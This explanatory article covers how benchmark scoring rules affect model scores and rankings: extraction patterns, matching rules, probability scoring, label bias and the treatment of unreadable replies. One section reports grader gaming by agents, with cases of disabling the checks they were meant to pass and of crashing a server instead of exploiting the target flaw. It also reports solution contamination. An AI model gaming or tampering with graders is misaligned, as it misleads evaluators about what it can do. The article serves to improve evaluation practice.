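# How matching and scoring rules in benchmarks shape which model behaviours score well

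## From a model's output to a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a procedure for marking what an AI system does on them. For language models, the programs behind chatbots, the tasks are often questions with known answers, and the result is usually a single number, such as 84% correct. That number depends on the marking as well as the model, though people tend to read it as a fact about the model. The marking determines which part of the reply counts as the answer, how closely it has to match the answer key, and how many points a blank earns. The whole procedure that turns outputs into a score is called the scoring rule. Two scoring rules can give the same outputs different scores, and the difference can favour one habit of answering over another.

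Benchmark scores can affect how models are developed, bought and used. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, points out that benchmarks help determine which improvements to a model count as useful. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, says it expects sound evaluation practice to inform what organisations buy and how they use it. During training, a developer who compares two versions of a model and keeps the higher-scoring one also keeps whatever behaviours the scoring rule happened to favour.

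### The stages of scoring

Suppose a benchmark includes the question "What is the capital of Australia?", and the reference answer in its answer key is "Canberra". One model writes "Canberra". A second writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra, a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne". A third writes "Sydney, Melbourne or Canberra". A reader can learn the capital from either of the first two outputs but would still have to look it up after reading the third. If each model keeps to its own style on every question, the three models have different response policies, meaning consistent ways of answering. The first answers briefly, the second at length, and the third with a list of candidates.

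Scoring starts with the model's output, which is usually text. For an agent (a model that uses tools to act on a computer), it may instead be an edited file or a changed database. The evaluator has already influenced this output through the wording of the prompt and limits such as a maximum reply length.

Next, a program extracts the answer. *Scorers*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, Inspect, describes one function that looks for a closing line of the form "ANSWER: X" and another that applies any search pattern the evaluator writes. It is easy to write a bad pattern. For example, one that takes the last city named would extract "Melbourne" from the second output above and "Canberra" from the third. In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that one model's accuracy on one civics subject rose from 20.8% to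 93.9% when they changed both the extraction method and the instructions to the model, so the rise cannot be credited to extraction alone. They now publish the share of answers the program could read beside each accuracy figure, so that readers can distinguish wrong answers from extraction failures.

A matching rule then determines whether the extracted answer agrees with the reference. Exact match gives credit only if the two are identical after fixed clean-up of case, spaces and punctuation. Substring match gives credit if the reference appears anywhere in the output. Token F1 measures how many words the answer and the reference share. An evaluator can also have a second language model, called a judge model, grade the answer. In Bean and colleagues' review of conference papers from 2018 to 2024, exact match, the strictest of these rules, was by far the most common. Of the benchmarks reviewed,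 81.3% used it at least in part and 40.7% used nothing else, while 17.1% used a judge model.

A scoring rule then converts the match result into credit for the item. The simplest rule gives full marks for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, but it does not settle how to count items where scoring fails. Inspect's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four items: one answer is right, one is wrong, the scoring code crashes on the third, and the judge model returns a verdict on the fourth that the program cannot read. If the run continues after the crash, the reported accuracy is 0.5, because only the first two items stay in the denominator. If the unreadable text had come from the model under test, the fourth item would have stayed in the denominator with a score of zero, and accuracy would have been one third.

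A model that fails to answer a question scores zero by default, the same as for a wrong answer, so guessing carries no penalty. A judge's failure to grade an answer can arguably be treated differently, by excluding the question, because the answer was never assessed. But if one model's wrong answers are unusually likely to confuse the judge, excluding them raises that model's accuracy.

The software then combines the marks. An evaluator may run each item several times, which means reducing several marks to one. If a model solves an item on one attempt out of five, the mean gives it 0.2, the maximum gives it 1, and a rule that requires success on every attempt gives it 0. Inspect's *Scoring Metrics* lists all of these options. It also explains that the software uses the first metric of the first score as the headline score, the single number by which a benchmark ranks models, unless the evaluator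 names another. The documentation warns that this default can pick the wrong metric if, for instance, a scorer lists its standard error before its accuracy.

The last stage, ranking, discards the size of the gaps between models' scores. When two scores are close, a change at any earlier stage that moves each by a point in opposite directions can swap the models' places.

### Precision, recall, F1 and rank correlation

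Many benchmarks test how well a model finds things, such as bugs in code, names in a document or tumours in a scan. The number of right answers is a poor summary of performance on these tasks, so evaluators sort the model's decisions into four kinds. Suppose 10 of a program's 100 functions contain a bug, and a model flags 8 functions, 6 of them correctly.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
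| True positive | flagged, and has a bug | 6 |
| False positive | flagged, but has no bug | 2 |
| False negative | has a bug, but not flagged | 4 |
| True negative | no bug, and not flagged | 88 |
| Precision | true positives ÷ everything flagged | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Recall | true positives ÷ everything with a bug | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.67 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. Its calculation does not use the 88 true negatives. A model that flagged all 100 functions would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.10, which average 0.55 but give an F1 of 0.18.

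F1 weights precision and recall equally, which reflects a judgment about which mistakes matter. An employer screening job applicants may want high recall, to avoid missing a strong candidate, or high precision, to keep out unqualified ones. This example comes from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It also advises evaluators to decide why they are testing before they decide how to score.

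Rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. The usual version, Spearman's, ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse, with values near 0 for no relation. For n models without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two rules rank four models the same way except for swapping the top two, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.8.

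Real cases can fall far below that. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, scored the same outputs from twelve models by string matching and by a judge model, and found a correlation of −0.273 between the two rankings. With only twelve models, chance could easily produce a correlation of that size (p = 0.39). The rankings therefore show no sign of agreement, but the result is too weak to call them opposed. The judge was also a small model, and its mistakes may account for some of the disagreement.

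Counting the pairs of submissions that two rankings place in opposite order is a more intuitive measure. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examines eight submissions that appear on both GSO and SWE-fficiency, two benchmarks that test whether agents can make programs run faster. The paper applies SWE-fficiency's method of combining scores to the GSO results and compares the resulting ranking with SWE-fficiency's official one. The correlation was 0.238, and 11 of the 28 pairs were in opposite order. The two benchmarks use different tasks, though, so the scoring rule accounts for only part of the mismatch.

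### Structural bias

Judging whether a scoring rule is unfair requires a standard outside the scores, and the natural place to look for one is the benchmark's purpose. A change in ranking between two rules does not show that either is unfair.

The score that rule R gives a model following response policy A is s_R(A). This score varies because a model's outputs are partly random and because the benchmark's items are a sample of those it might have contained. The expected score, E[s_R(A)], is the average over both sources of variation. Rule R has a structural bias for a stated purpose if two policies, A and B, serve that purpose equally well but E[s_R(A)] and E[s_R(B)] differ, or if A serves it worse than B but E[s_R(A)] is higher.

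Suppose a model can answer 70 of 100 factual questions, however it phrases the answers. A scoring rule gives it 70 on average when it replies in single words and 57 when it replies in sentences. If the benchmark is meant to measure factual knowledge, the rule has a bias of 13 points against sentences.

Educational testing has a closely related concept called "differential test functioning". The *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines it as the situation where people from different groups have the same standing on the trait under test but different expected scores. In benchmarks, response policies take the place of groups. Students can't change their native language for an exam, but a developer can change a model's response policy with one line in the prompt or a little training, which is often much easier than making the model more able.

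Under this definition, whether a rule is biased depends on the purpose. The two correct Canberra answers are about equally good for a person who asked the question, so a rule that separates them is biased. If a program will copy the output into a database field headed "capital", the full sentence is a failure, and a rule that marks it wrong is measuring something the user needs. Pall makes this point about questions on Indian financial regulation, where a model might write "19,000 crore" and the reference read "Rs. 19,000 crore" (a crore is ten million rupees). String matching failed one model on 99 items that the judge also reviewed, and the judge accepted 93 of those answers. Pall still regards the strict figure as the right one for a company whose software can only read the reference format, but it is a bad guide to whether the model understood the regulations.

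Whether a benchmark is biased depends on what it is meant to measure, which is often unclear. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed defined what they set out to measure, and that 47.8% of those definitions were contested. When the purpose is that vague, two people can agree on the facts about the scores and still disagree about whether the benchmark is biased.

*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), a paper on choosing which model should handle which query, describes two borderline cases. In the first, a scoring rule counts an item as correct only if the model gets it right in two separate runs. Gemini 3.7 Flash rises under this rule because it never loses a correct answer between runs, while Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash each lose 16. The paper does not count this as bias, because the rule is defined to reward consistency. That defence works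 if the user needs consistency, but not if the purpose is to estimate how often a model is right on a single try, because the rule then penalises variation that is irrelevant to that purpose.

The other case concerns replies cut off by a length limit. Leaving those items out moves up Qwen3.7 Plus, the model with the most cut-off replies. The paper attributes this to its own choice of limit and reports the results both ways. That seems right about the limit, but dropping the items is a scoring decision that would help any model that gives overlong replies to questions that are hard for it.

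### Noise, leakage and tampering

Scores can mislead for other reasons, and the remedies differ.

Noise is random error, some of which comes from having a limited number of items. For a model with a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points on 100 independent questions and about 0.5 on 10,000. A larger benchmark reduces this noise but not the 13-point bias in the earlier example, which it would only measure more precisely. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0% of benchmark papers. Using data from 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks, NIST has shown that one family of statistical models in many cases estimates uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

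Graders also add random error. Suppose a judge model reverses the correct verdict on a fraction e of items, chosen at random. A model with true accuracy p then has an expected score of p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. If p is 0.70 and e is 0.05, the expected score is 0.68, two points too low, whether the model answers in single words or paragraphs. If the judge errs more often on paragraphs, e depends on the model's answering policy, and the error becomes a structural bias.

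Leakage means that the model had access to the answers. It may have seen the questions in training or found the solution online during the test. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI's Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman call the improper use of such information "solution contamination". The matching rule is not at fault, because the answer is correct; the problem is how the model got it. Using new, private questions fixes leakage but would not remove a structural bias.

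Tampering is interference with the grader, as when a coding agent disables the checks that its program was supposed to pass. Hamin and Edelman classify this as "grader gaming", a wider category that covers any exploitation of a gap in automated scoring. Another of their examples is an agent that crashes a server with a flood of traffic when the task was to exploit a particular security flaw. Disabling the checks stops the scoring rule from running as written, so the evaluator has to put the grader out of the agent's reach. When the agent crashes the server, the rule runs as written but gives credit for the wrong thing. This is structural bias in the sense defined above, and only a change to the rule will remove it.

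## Finding the answer in the output

Before a scorer can mark a reply, it has to identify which part is the answer. If a model discusses options B, C and D before settling on C, the scorer needs a rule for selecting one of the three letters. If C is correct but the rule selects B, the reply is marked wrong. Most rules work on replies that have the format their designers expected, but they differ in which other replies they fail to extract the answer from.

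### Patterns in the text

The method that takes the least computation is to search for a prescribed closing phrase, such as "Answer: B", with a regular expression, a pattern that describes the text to find. When the search finds nothing, Inspect gives a score of zero and records whether the reply was empty or in the wrong format, so the evaluator can count such failures separately.

No list of patterns covers everything a model might write. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues used 18 patterns in *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (2025), from "Answer: (A)" to "the correct answer is A", but still missed the answer in a reply that ended "The most probable answer may be C". Evaluators therefore add fallback rules. The pipeline in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) has five patterns and, if all fail, takes the last letter that follows "answer" or "correct". The rule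 in *EffGen* (2026), a paper on small-model agents, takes the first letter when a final answer contains several.

Taking the first option letter in a reply as the answer penalises models that reason before answering, while taking the last letter penalises models that explain their answer afterwards. For example, "B ignores friction, so C" and "C, because B ignores friction" both choose C, but a first-letter rule extracts B from the first reply and a last-letter rule extracts B from the second.

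Arithmetic benchmarks often take the last number in the reply as the answer, so a model that writes "She has 12 left of the original 50" is scored as answering 50. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a stricter rule for a multilingual maths benchmark, which requires a set phrase in each language and takes the last number after it. The code for that rule treats a full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros that follow, so it would turn the German "1.000", meaning one thousand, into 1. The paper's own rule takes the last number anywhere in the reply, so a model can leave out the phrase and still be marked correct, but it can be marked wrong if it checks its work after the answer and ends on a different number.

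These losses can be large, and they vary widely between models. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 open models to end with "Final answer: [answer]" on 15 tasks, and compared pattern-based scores with the verdicts of a judge model that agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. On maths problems, Llama-3 70B (70 billion parameters) lost 30.4 points under pattern-based scoring, 29.0 of them because the program could not extract its answers, and it fell about 13 places. The much smaller Llama-3 8B lost only 0.8 points to failed extraction. Qwen-3 32B lost 23.8 points on multiple choice, but nearly all of that came from comparing the strings after extraction, which is a separate problem.

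A rule that extracts the answer from a model's output has more text to misread when the model reasons at length before answering. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested five extraction rules on five such models, using MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions. A strict rule that searched for "answer is X" ranked Qwen3-8B above Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B. A looser rule that also accepted "X is the answer" ranked the 14B model first and the 8B model third. In one reply, Qwen3-32B wrote out the text of its chosen option instead of the letter. The strict rule found nothing, and a rule that takes the last single capital letter returned "C", which was a unit of measurement.

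### Structured output and a second model

An evaluator can avoid searching for the answer by making the model fill in a form, such as one with a field named "answer", but this may change what the model writes. When Jo and colleagues asked for such a field, the Qwen3 models' scores were unimpressive and R1-Llama-8B did particularly badly. Software can also enforce a format by blocking any token that would break it. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values from Coronary Angiography* (2026), this constraint lowered most scores for models reading medical reports, and recall fell the most. Whether such an effect is a bias depends on what the benchmark is for, as with the database field headed "capital".

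Another option is to have a second model read the reply and report which answer it gives. A second model can interpret wording such as "may be C", but if it also sees the question, it may answer the question itself. Molfese and colleagues tested for this problem in xFinder, a pair of models trained to extract answers. They gave it a reply that listed every option and said one was right without saying which, so the correct output was "no valid answer". The larger xFinder model chose an option anyway on 58.9% of questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, and 68.2% of its choices were correct. A model that gave this reply to every question would therefore score about 40%, compared with 25% for guessing. The same calculation gives about 56% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

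The extractor also rarely flags contradictory replies. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 replies that argued for several options, and the larger xFinder model flagged 10.9% of them as invalid. It flagged 1.9% of another 1,000 in which the reasoning supported one option but the conclusion named a different one. The second result is less worrying, because those replies do state a conclusion, and an evaluator could reasonably score the model on it.

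Jo and colleagues instead feed the original model's reasoning back to it, followed by "Answer:", and score what it writes next. This beat the best hand-written rule for each model by 1.2 to 5.0 points, and it ranked the Qwen3 models in order of size. The ranking is weak evidence for the method, since a larger model need not be better. Stronger evidence comes from their check of 300 disagreements, in which human readers sided with the regenerated answer far more often. However, because the model is answering again, its new answer can differ from the one it first stated.

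### Scoring options by probability

When a question has a fixed list of options, an evaluator who can see the model's probabilities can use them to compare the options without needing a reply. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the text before it. For question x and an option with tokens t₁ to tₙ, the total log-probability is L = Σ log P(tⱼ | x, t₁…tⱼ₋₁), and the per-token average is L/n.

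Suppose option A has two tokens with log-probabilities of −1.5 each, and option B has five at −0.8 each. Scoring by total selects A (−3.0 against −4.0), while scoring by average selects B, whose tokens have the higher log-probability. The model assigns A as a whole about 2.7 times the probability of B, but it assigns each token of B a higher probability than each token of A.

| Rule | What the scorer picks | What it tends to favour |
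|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | the option with the highest L | short options |
| Average per token | the option with the highest L/n | long options with predictable wording |
| Most probable letter | the likeliest of A, B, C and D | models used to lettered questions |
| Generated text | the option the extractor finds | models that reason first and keep to the format |

Every extra token lowers the total, and *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) warns that this rule may often default to the shortest option. *Beyond Metrics* (2024) points out that the average has a different weakness, because it depends on how a model splits text into tokens. If another model split option A into four tokens with the same total of −3.0, A's average would be −0.75 and A would win again.

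Dividing by the number of characters removes that dependence but can add a new bias. *OLMES* (2024) notes that "yes" gains from having one more character than "no". If a model gives "no" a probability of 0.5 and "yes" 0.4, the log-probabilities per character are −0.35 and −0.31, so the scorer picks "yes". Another correction subtracts the option's log-probability without the question, to remove the advantage of common phrases. No correction is best in every case. In *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), dividing by characters often beat dividing by tokens on two commonsense benchmarks, but not for every training method.

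Comparing single letters avoids the length problem, but the model has to connect each letter with its option. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) found that small models gave a clearer signal when the scorer compared full answers without showing the model the list of options. They also ranked six 2-billion-parameter Norwegian models under two complete setups, which put 12 of the 15 pairs of models in opposite order. The model trained on one web corpus ranked first under one setup and last under the other, so a developer choosing training data could have drawn opposite conclusions. The setups also differed in other ways, including how they combined tasks, so the use of letters explains only part of the reversal.

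Companies often hide their models' probabilities, so a benchmark may score open and closed models differently. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) scores open models by length-normalised probability and closed ones by their generated text. Any gap between the two groups then reflects the scoring rule as well as mathematical ability.

### Agreement with human readers

Molfese and colleagues compared these methods with human annotation. Four annotators read 1,000 replies to MMLU-Redux questions from eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and recorded the option chosen in each reply, if any. The table shows agreement as Cohen's kappa times 100, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

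| Method | Free reply | Reasoning first | Fixed format | Solved examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Most probable letter | 74.7 | – | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Larger xFinder model | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Another annotator | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

All the automatic methods did well when the prompt fixed the format, and all did worse on free replies. This affects what an evaluator would conclude about reasoning. When patterns extracted the answers, average accuracy was 57.7% with a fixed format and 57.6% with reasoning first, so reasoning seems to make no difference. When xFinder extracted them, accuracy rose from 58.0% to 60.3%. Patterns found no answer in 8.2% of the reasoned replies. Some of those replies contained no valid answer, as annotators found none in 29 of 250 reasoned replies, compared with 5 of 250 in the fixed format.

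The rankings moved too. On OpenBookQA, another science benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B came fourth of eight by patterns with 77.0%, and first by xFinder with 85.2%.

### Label and position bias

Lettered options can also introduce bias, because a model may prefer a letter or position regardless of the option's content, or copy a pattern from solved examples in the prompt. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) measured this bias with NonsenseQA, a set of 1,000 questions made of random words, each with four random options and a randomly chosen correct answer. Knowledge doesn't help with these questions, so a model should score about 25% on an unbiased test. The researchers put five solved examples before each question and moved the correct answers to the same position in the examples and the questions. A model could then score well by noticing that the answer was always C, for example.

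When the options were lettered and the models replied with a letter, the 13 open models averaged 66.8%, ranging from 40.3% for Ministral-3-8B to 95.4% for GPT-OSS-20B. Spotting the pattern takes some skill, but a science benchmark isn't meant to measure that skill.

The proposed fix replaces the letters with dashes and has the model answer with the full text of its chosen option. A small model then finds the listed option closest in meaning to that answer. The average score fell to 34.7%, and every model moved closer to 25%, though GPT-OSS-20B still scored 54.0%. The exact figures need some caution because the paper gives conflicting scores for the original order of the options. An appendix puts all models near 25%, while the results table lists scores as high as 99.4%.

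On five real benchmarks, the repair cut the variance in accuracy between arrangements to 0.33 of its original value. The variance fell most on CommonsenseQA, to 0.11 of its original value, and barely changed on the ten-option MMLU-Pro, at 0.99. Average accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by 4.6 points across all arrangements but rose by 0.5 in the original order, which suggests that most of the loss was credit for the shortcut. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy fell by 2.5 points even in the original order, so the repair may do real harm there. The repair also leaves position bias in place. With it, Phi-4 scored 52.8% on MMLU-Pro in the original order and 34.3% in its worst arrangement.

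### When there is no valid answer

Some replies contain no usable answer, and the evaluator has to decide how to score them. Suppose model X gives a usable answer 80% of the time and is right in 60% of those cases, while model Y always gives a usable answer and is right 55% of the time. Assume that X's failures to give a usable answer are unrelated to question difficulty.

| Treatment of unreadable replies | Model X | Model Y |
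|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 48% | 55% |
| Replace with a random choice of four | 53% | 55% |
| Retry once, then count as wrong | 57.6% | 55% |
| Drop | 60% | 55% |

Counting unreadable replies as wrong favours models that keep to the format. Retrying favours models whose failures are accidental, and gives them extra attempts. Dropping unreadable replies, as with the cut-off replies described earlier, favours models that fail on hard questions. Replacing them with random answers gives an unreadable reply a higher expected score than a readable wrong one. Fallback patterns can have a similar effect. The one that Nowak and colleagues quote from MMLU-Pro accepts any standalone capital from A to J, so "I cannot tell" is scored as option I.

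Running out of tokens is a common reason for a missing answer, and it mostly lowers the scores of models that reason at length. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) gave four models up to 4,096 tokens per question. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen-3 32B hit the limit 59.7% of the time and LLaMA-3.3 70B 0.5%. On the maths benchmark MATH-500, GPT-OSS 20B led with about 71% when unfinished replies counted as wrong, but Qwen-3 32B led with 86.7% on the problems that all four models finished. Comparing models only on the problems they all finished is fairer than dropping each model's own unfinished replies, but it can leave few questions, as on GPQA, where 71 of 198 remained.

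The extraction rule also affects whether an unfinished reply counts as invalid. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), a model with a 512-token limit on school maths problems was right in 99.0% of the replies it finished. Extraction rules and follow-up passes recovered correct answers from 31.8% of the unfinished replies.

Raising the token limit is often the simplest remedy. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), going from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 items and harmed none. In a separate test, going from 1,024 to 4,096 changed almost nothing and added 2.9 tokens to the average reply. Harder problems need far more tokens. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that even with a limit of 32,768 tokens, reasoning models ran out on 6.8% to 11.4% of attempts at AIME, a competition maths benchmark, compared with 0.3% to 6.8% for the other models.

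## Comparing short answers: exact, word-overlap and substring matching

After extracting an answer, a program has to check whether it agrees with the reference. Suppose a question asks for the largest dividend a bank may pay, and the reference is "19,000 crore", with the currency, rupees, left out. "Rs. 19,000 crore" is the same answer, and "18,000 crore" is wrong. A person can see this immediately, but the usual rules for short answers only compare characters or words.

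### Clean-up and the three rules

Exact match and token F1 took their usual form in *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a reading test with more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. Every answer was a stretch of text from the passage, so there were few ways to write a correct one. Researchers then used the same measures for questions with no set passage, which a model answers in its own words, as *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) describes. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) still reports both measures.

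The official SQuAD scoring script, available as Hugging Face's *compute score*, converts the output and the reference to lower case, deletes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and collapses repeated spaces. For example, "Rs. 19,000 crore" becomes "rs 19000 crore".

These steps suit names and short phrases, but they can destroy information. The script turns "1.5" into "15", so the two match. It also removes the "A" in "Vitamin A" as an article, so the answer "vitamin" counts as an exact match. Other languages need different steps. For a multilingual benchmark, *On the Tip of the Tongue* also removes Spanish and Arabic articles and splits Chinese and Japanese text into single characters. This splitting means that F1 scores in Chinese and Japanese can't be compared with those in the other languages.

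On the cleaned text, exact match gives 1 if the output and reference are identical, and substring match gives 1 if the output contains the reference as an unbroken run of characters. Token F1 applies the F1 formula to words, ignoring their order. If the output has m words, the reference has n, and they share c, then precision is c/m, recall is c/n, and F1 is 2c/(m + n).

If an item has several reference answers, the SQuAD script compares the output with each and keeps the highest score. With "19,000 crore" as the only reference, the rules give these scores:

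| Output | Correct? | Exact match | Token F1 | Substring match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19,000 crore | yes | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Rs. 19,000 crore | yes | 0 | 0.80 | 1 |
| nineteen thousand crore | yes | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Its maximum eligible dividend for that year works out at 19,000 crore | yes | 0 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 18,000 crore | no | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 18,000 crore or 19,000 crore | undecided | 0 | 0.57 | 1 |

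Token F1 gives the wrong answer "18,000 crore" a higher score than two of the correct ones. The wrong answer scores 0.50 because it shares the word "crore" with the reference, and "5 crore" would score the same. The correct sentence has 12 words, so its F1 is 2 × 2/(12 + 2), or 0.29. With this reference, any correct answer of more than six words scores below "18,000 crore".

Substring match handles the long sentence well, but it ignores everything around the matching text. It accepts "not 19,000 crore", and it accepts "119,000 crore" because the characters of the reference appear inside the larger number. It also rejects correct answers that are shorter than the reference, so "19,000 crore" would fail if the reference were "Rs. 19,000 crore".

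Some evaluators fix this last problem by also accepting an output that appears inside the reference, but then "crore" alone would pass. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) removed this reverse match and rescored 35,821 questions. Accuracy fell only slightly, by 1.48 points for the original model and 0.31 for the paper's own trained version, which kept its lead.

### Numbers and formulas

When the answer is a number, a program can compare values. Inspect has an option that strips dollar, euro and pound signs and thousands separators before it compares two numbers. An evaluator can also allow a tolerance, t, and accept an output x for a reference r whenever |x − r| ≤ t|r|. If the reference is 19,000 and the tolerance is 1%, the rule accepts anything from 18,810 to 19,190. A tolerance makes sense for a measurement or an estimate, where rounding is harmless, but not for a legal limit.

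Units need separate treatment. Because 19,000 crore rupees is 190 billion rupees, comparing only the numbers would reject a correct answer of "190 billion" and accept "19,000 rupees", which is too small by a factor of ten million.

Symbolic equivalence does the same for formulas. A program parses both expressions and uses algebra to check whether they are equal, so "1/2" matches "0.5" and (x + 1)² matches x² + 2x + 1. Inspect's version uses SymPy, a Python algebra library, and marks an answer wrong if the comparison exceeds a time limit, which gives simple forms a slight advantage. Equivalence checks can also accept answers that don't complete the task. If the task is to factorise x² + 2x + 1, a model could pass by copying out the expression, so the rule also needs to check the form of the answer.

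### The effect of answer length

A change in wording alone can change F1 substantially. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, with three answering prompts. Average F1 was 18.7% with one prompt, 36.1% with another and 52.9% with a prompt that asked for terse answers. The paper attributes the whole difference to verbosity. Verbosity probably explains most of it, but the prompts may also have changed how often the model was right.

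In the paper's example, the answer "The country is Sweden" gets an F1 score of 0.40 against the reference "Sweden". The SQuAD script would delete "the" and give 0.50, so the F1 score depends on how the text is cleaned up before scoring.

Answer length can also distort the results of experiments that aren't about style. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, gave models one to five documents and asked questions about them. When the documents came from different genres, a judge model marked more answers correct as the number of documents rose, but exact match and F1 drifted down as the answers grew longer. Token recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the output, rose with the judge's score. A researcher who relied on F1 would have concluded that the extra documents made the answers worse.

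After Pall adjusted for task and model, the length of an answer that failed string matching did not predict whether the judge would accept it.

### Agreement with human graders

People also lose points on exact match. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least three human answers to each test question and scored one against the others. Humans scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most mismatches came from inessential words. For example, one person chose "monsoon trough" and another chose "movement of the monsoon trough".

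The gap is wider for language models. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, sampled 200 questions from four reading benchmarks and dropped those with a faulty reference, which left 161. Eight open models answered each remaining question, and one of two annotators marked each of the 1,288 answers correct or incorrect. The average correlation with these marks was 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for F1. For three models used as judges, the correlations were 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85.

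A low correlation between exact match and human judgment can come entirely from right answers that exact match rejects. Suppose a human judges 80 of 100 answers correct, and exact match accepts 20 of those and none of the wrong ones. Exact match agrees with the human on 40 answers, but the correlation is 0.25, so a correlation of 0.22 does not mean that exact match is right 22% of the time.

The 0.22 average also seems too low. It covers only seven models because the eighth, Llama 3.1 70B, had no exact matches among its sampled answers, and a correlation is undefined when one of the two scores never varies. Yet on the study's larger samples, of about 1,000 questions per benchmark, the same model scored 61.0% by exact match on one benchmark and 34.2% on another, so a random sample would almost certainly have included some matches. The smaller sample seems to contain too many answers that exact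 match rejects, which would make exact match look worse than it is.

The F1 result depends on the cut-off Ho and colleagues used to turn a score between 0 and 1 into a verdict. Their main analysis counted scores of 0.5 or above as correct. A cut-off of 0.3 raised the correlation to 0.45, and one of 0.8 lowered it to 0.24. No cut-off works in the dividend example, because any that accepts the correct sentence, which scores 0.29, also accepts the wrong answer "18,000 crore", which scores 0.50.

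Evaluators seldom check such choices. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on measuring how uncertain a model is about its answers. Of these, 61 used automated rules to decide which answers were correct, and only 14 of the 61 compared the rule with human judgment. When Ilia and Aziz made that comparison for one model's answers to trivia questions, exact match was among the worst rules. ROUGE-L, an overlap measure that takes word order into account, was middling with a cut-off of 0.3 and good with 0.1. Some of the surveyed papers had used 0.5 or 0.7.

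Substring match has a better record, at least for ranking models. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had people mark nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. Exact match agreed with the human marks 26 percentage points less often than people agreed with one another. On Scott's pi, which measures agreement corrected for chance, substring match scored 64 and people scored 96, so substring match made many errors on individual answers. But it ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with a correlation of 0.99, because its errors affected all of them in much the same way.

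That result may not carry over to other models. The nine differed widely in ability, from small Llama 2 models to GPT-4 Turbo, and the prompts showed them short answers to imitate. Ho and colleagues let their models reason before answering, and the models differed much more in style. On one benchmark, Mixtral 8x7B scored 13.9% by exact match and Llama 3.1 8B 46.3%. After the best judge had reviewed the answers that exact match rejected, Mixtral led 81.2% to 70.7%.

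Substring matching also rejects correct answers. In *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024), it gave a trained model 69.1%, while a judge model gave it 88.4%, partly because substring matching cannot match "6" with "six".

### The reward for listing candidates

An evaluator who moves from exact match to substring match stops penalising long answers but starts rewarding lists of possible answers. Suppose a model gives Canberra a 50% chance of being Australia's capital and Sydney 40%. Under substring match, its expected score is 0.5 if it names only Canberra and 0.9 if it names both, although the user learns less from the answer that names both.

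Token F1 reduces this reward but does not always remove it. If one of the two words in "Canberra, Sydney" is right, the answer's F1 is 2/(2 + 1), or 0.67. With a 0.9 chance that one is right, the expected score is 0.67 × 0.9 = 0.6, still higher than the 0.5 for a single guess. If the model writes "Canberra or Sydney", the extra word lowers F1 to 0.5 and the expected score to 0.45, which is below the single guess. When the candidates are single words separated only by a comma, naming two has a higher expected score than naming one whenever the second is more than half as likely as the first.

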